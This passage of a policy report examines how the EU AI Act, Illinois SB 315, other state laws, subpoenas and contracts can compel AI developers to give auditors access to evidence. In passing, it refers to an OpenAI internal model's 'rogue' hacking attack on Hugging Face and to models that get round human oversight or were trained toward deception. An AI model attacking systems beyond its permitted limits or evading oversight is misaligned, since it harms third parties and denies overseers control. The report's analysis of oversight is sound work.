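The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, compulsory powers over the developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can then require access to the model, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

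Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or denying access for an evaluation, even if it has broken no other rule. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. These fines have been available since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market.

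Enforcement could still take a long time, because the Commission has to hear the company before fining it, and the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission took almost two years to reach its decision against X under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it isn't clear how far the Commission's powers extend to a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had used only internally.

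An auditor hired by the company gains no right from these articles. If OpenAI refused Apollo some logs, Apollo could alert the Commission as far as its confidentiality terms allowed, and the Commission might request the same logs, but the Commission would not have to show them to Apollo.

The EU's code of practice is closer to what auditors want. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, with adequate access and time. A company can skip this if it shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

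The code is voluntary, but until formal standards replace it, a company can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory that refused its evaluators access would lose its easiest proof of compliance and give the Commission a reason to use Articles 91 and 92, though it would not be fined simply for breaking the code.

### Illinois gives a right to the auditor

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law that requires independent audits of AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with laws that rely on developers' self-reporting. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

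The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to hire an auditor every year. The auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read materials on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no copies. Unlike Apollo's terms with OpenAI, the Act doesn't list either concern as a reason to withhold a document.

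If the company refuses, the auditor can't sue under the Act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that only the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can enforce it. But the auditor checks compliance with the same section of the law that grants access, so it can report the refusal as a breach. The company then has 30 days to publish the report and send a copy to the attorney general.

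The company can redact trade secrets and security matters, even from the attorney general's copy, if it describes each redaction and justifies it as far as secrecy allows. The Act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to list refused requests. The auditor has to describe the information it reviewed, so a careful reader might notice what is missing, but a list of refusals would be much better.

The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A company hiding a serious problem would willingly pay that, so bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

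The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules should prevent some conflicts of interest, but the company can hire a more accommodating auditor the next year.

### New York, California and the gap between promises and law

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Neither requires an outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. OpenAI has endorsed the provisions these two laws share with Illinois's as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Those shared provisions do not include the audit requirement.

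California and Illinois do offer a less obvious way to enforce access. Both require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they use outside assessors. If a company's framework said that evaluators could see every training log, the state could penalise the company for withholding one. The company could remove the promise later, but under the Illinois law it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

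Two California bills from 2025 concerned auditors more directly. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI models, and would have given certified developers an advantage in court if sued for harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on their independence. Neither bill in its 2025 form would have required a developer to show an auditor anything.

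| Law or code | Who gains a right to evidence | Penalty for refusing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Nobody directly; signatories promise evaluators access | None directly | Since 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor, but only the state can enforce it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |
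| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor | None for refusing an auditor | From January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | No outside auditor, unless the company promises access in its framework | Up to $1 million for breaking the framework | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, in their 2025 versions | None for refusing an auditor | Proposed in 2025 |

### Investigators with subpoenas

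Government investigators can demand evidence without an audit agreement, but they usually start after something has gone wrong. In mid-October 2026, about three months after the Hugging Face attack, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A company that ignores such a demand can face a federal court order, and then punishment for contempt. When the agency confirmed its inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violation, Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

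California's dispute with OpenAI shows how slowly even these powers can work. In the autumn, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had answered with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

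Bonta's office said the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that it was engaging constructively with the state. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, OpenAI had given a state with subpoena powers less information than it gave three invited researchers in August. A company's lawyers would naturally treat the two differently, since the researchers were studying one incident on agreed terms and the state was building a case.

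The lawsuit gives California stronger tools, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and punish it for disobeying. In some cases, a court may also presume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed was unfavourable to that party. This is the legal form of adverse inference, and unlike a reader's suspicion, it can decide who wins the case.

California wants a court order that would change OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That order is probably a greater threat to OpenAI than the penalties the state also seeks, which are $2,500 per violation according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalties would total $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents alleged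 in the complaint as one violation, but they could be far higher if it counted every consumer whom OpenAI allegedly misled.

A subpoena can also make an auditor's work harder. On 20 August, Alabama asked OpenAI to name every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about a model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state may have wanted to find witnesses, but an engineer who expects to be named has a reason to say less to everyone, including an embedded evaluator. Auditors who promise confidentiality should tell staff that a court might override it.

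### Insurers, customers and investors

Private parties with money at stake can act faster than a court. A lender could write a loan so that the interest rate rises if an auditor reports that the company refused access. On a loan of $10 billion, an increase of half a percentage point would cost the borrower $50 million a year, 50 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. Lenders already attach similar conditions to financial audits.

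Insurers could require an audit before they cover a developer, as they often inspect a factory before insuring it. But they can also decline to cover a risk, and then they have no reason to pay anyone to examine it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude some AI risks from business policies.

Large customers could ask for an audit report before signing a contract, but they would probably ask mainly about failures that would hurt them. A bank, for example, wants to know whether a chatbot leaks account details and has less reason to care whether an unreleased model attacked another company. Customers also have few leading developers to choose from, so if every one of those developers refused to provide the same evidence, customers would have no better alternative.

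Investors benefit from a safe company but also from an early launch, which a thorough audit can delay. They may still react strongly if an auditor says publicly that it could not verify something, as Wirecard's shareholders did in 2020. A privately held AI developer won't face that pressure as quickly.

### Can contracts do the job until the statutes arrive?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, auditors in the United States will mostly depend on contracts for access. There is a serious case that contracts are good enough, and perhaps better than a legal duty. METR's access at Anthropic is the widest known for any outside evaluator, and no law required it. A contract can also let auditors examine whether training rewarded deception, while an audit under a statute tends to check whether the company did what it was supposed to do.

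The Illinois audit mostly checks whether developers follow their own policies, which is why Akerman, a law firm, calls the bill "intentionally modest." The law requires those policies to address models that get round human oversight, and the auditor has to assess the company's internal controls. But the company decides how demanding its policies are. Because the state can punish it for breaking any promise it makes, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less.

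A legally required audit could also displace a better one, because a company that has passed it may see no reason to let other evaluators read its code. Wirecard answered KPMG's doubts by pointing to its ordinary annual audit, though its case also shows that a company under enough pressure may commission both kinds of audit.

Contracts bind only the companies willing to sign them, which are probably the ones with less to hide. They also expire, so a developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew its agreement instead of breaking it, and no court will order it to sign another. A statute binds unwilling developers too, and it applies every year. It also puts rivals under the same duty, so an open company isn't at a disadvantage to a secretive one.

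Statutes can be badly designed too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework under which CAISI, a government centre, would test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Unless delays caused by the developer extended the deadline, it could benefit from answering questions slowly. The institute relies on liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, to make the rest of the framework effective.

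Congress could also change the states' rules. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions a proposed federal bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, would have let developers comply with a federal law instead if the state judged its requirements, including those on audits, at least equivalent. A weaker federal law that overrode state laws could reduce those requirements.

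Contracts are therefore a reasonable stopgap only for developers that want outside scrutiny. The risk that legal duties will narrow audits is mainly a reason to draft those duties carefully. A statute could guarantee access and require auditors to report every refusal without limiting the audit to the company's own policies. In the meantime, an auditor could ask for a contract that runs past January 2028 and says that a legally required audit doesn't replace the contracted one.
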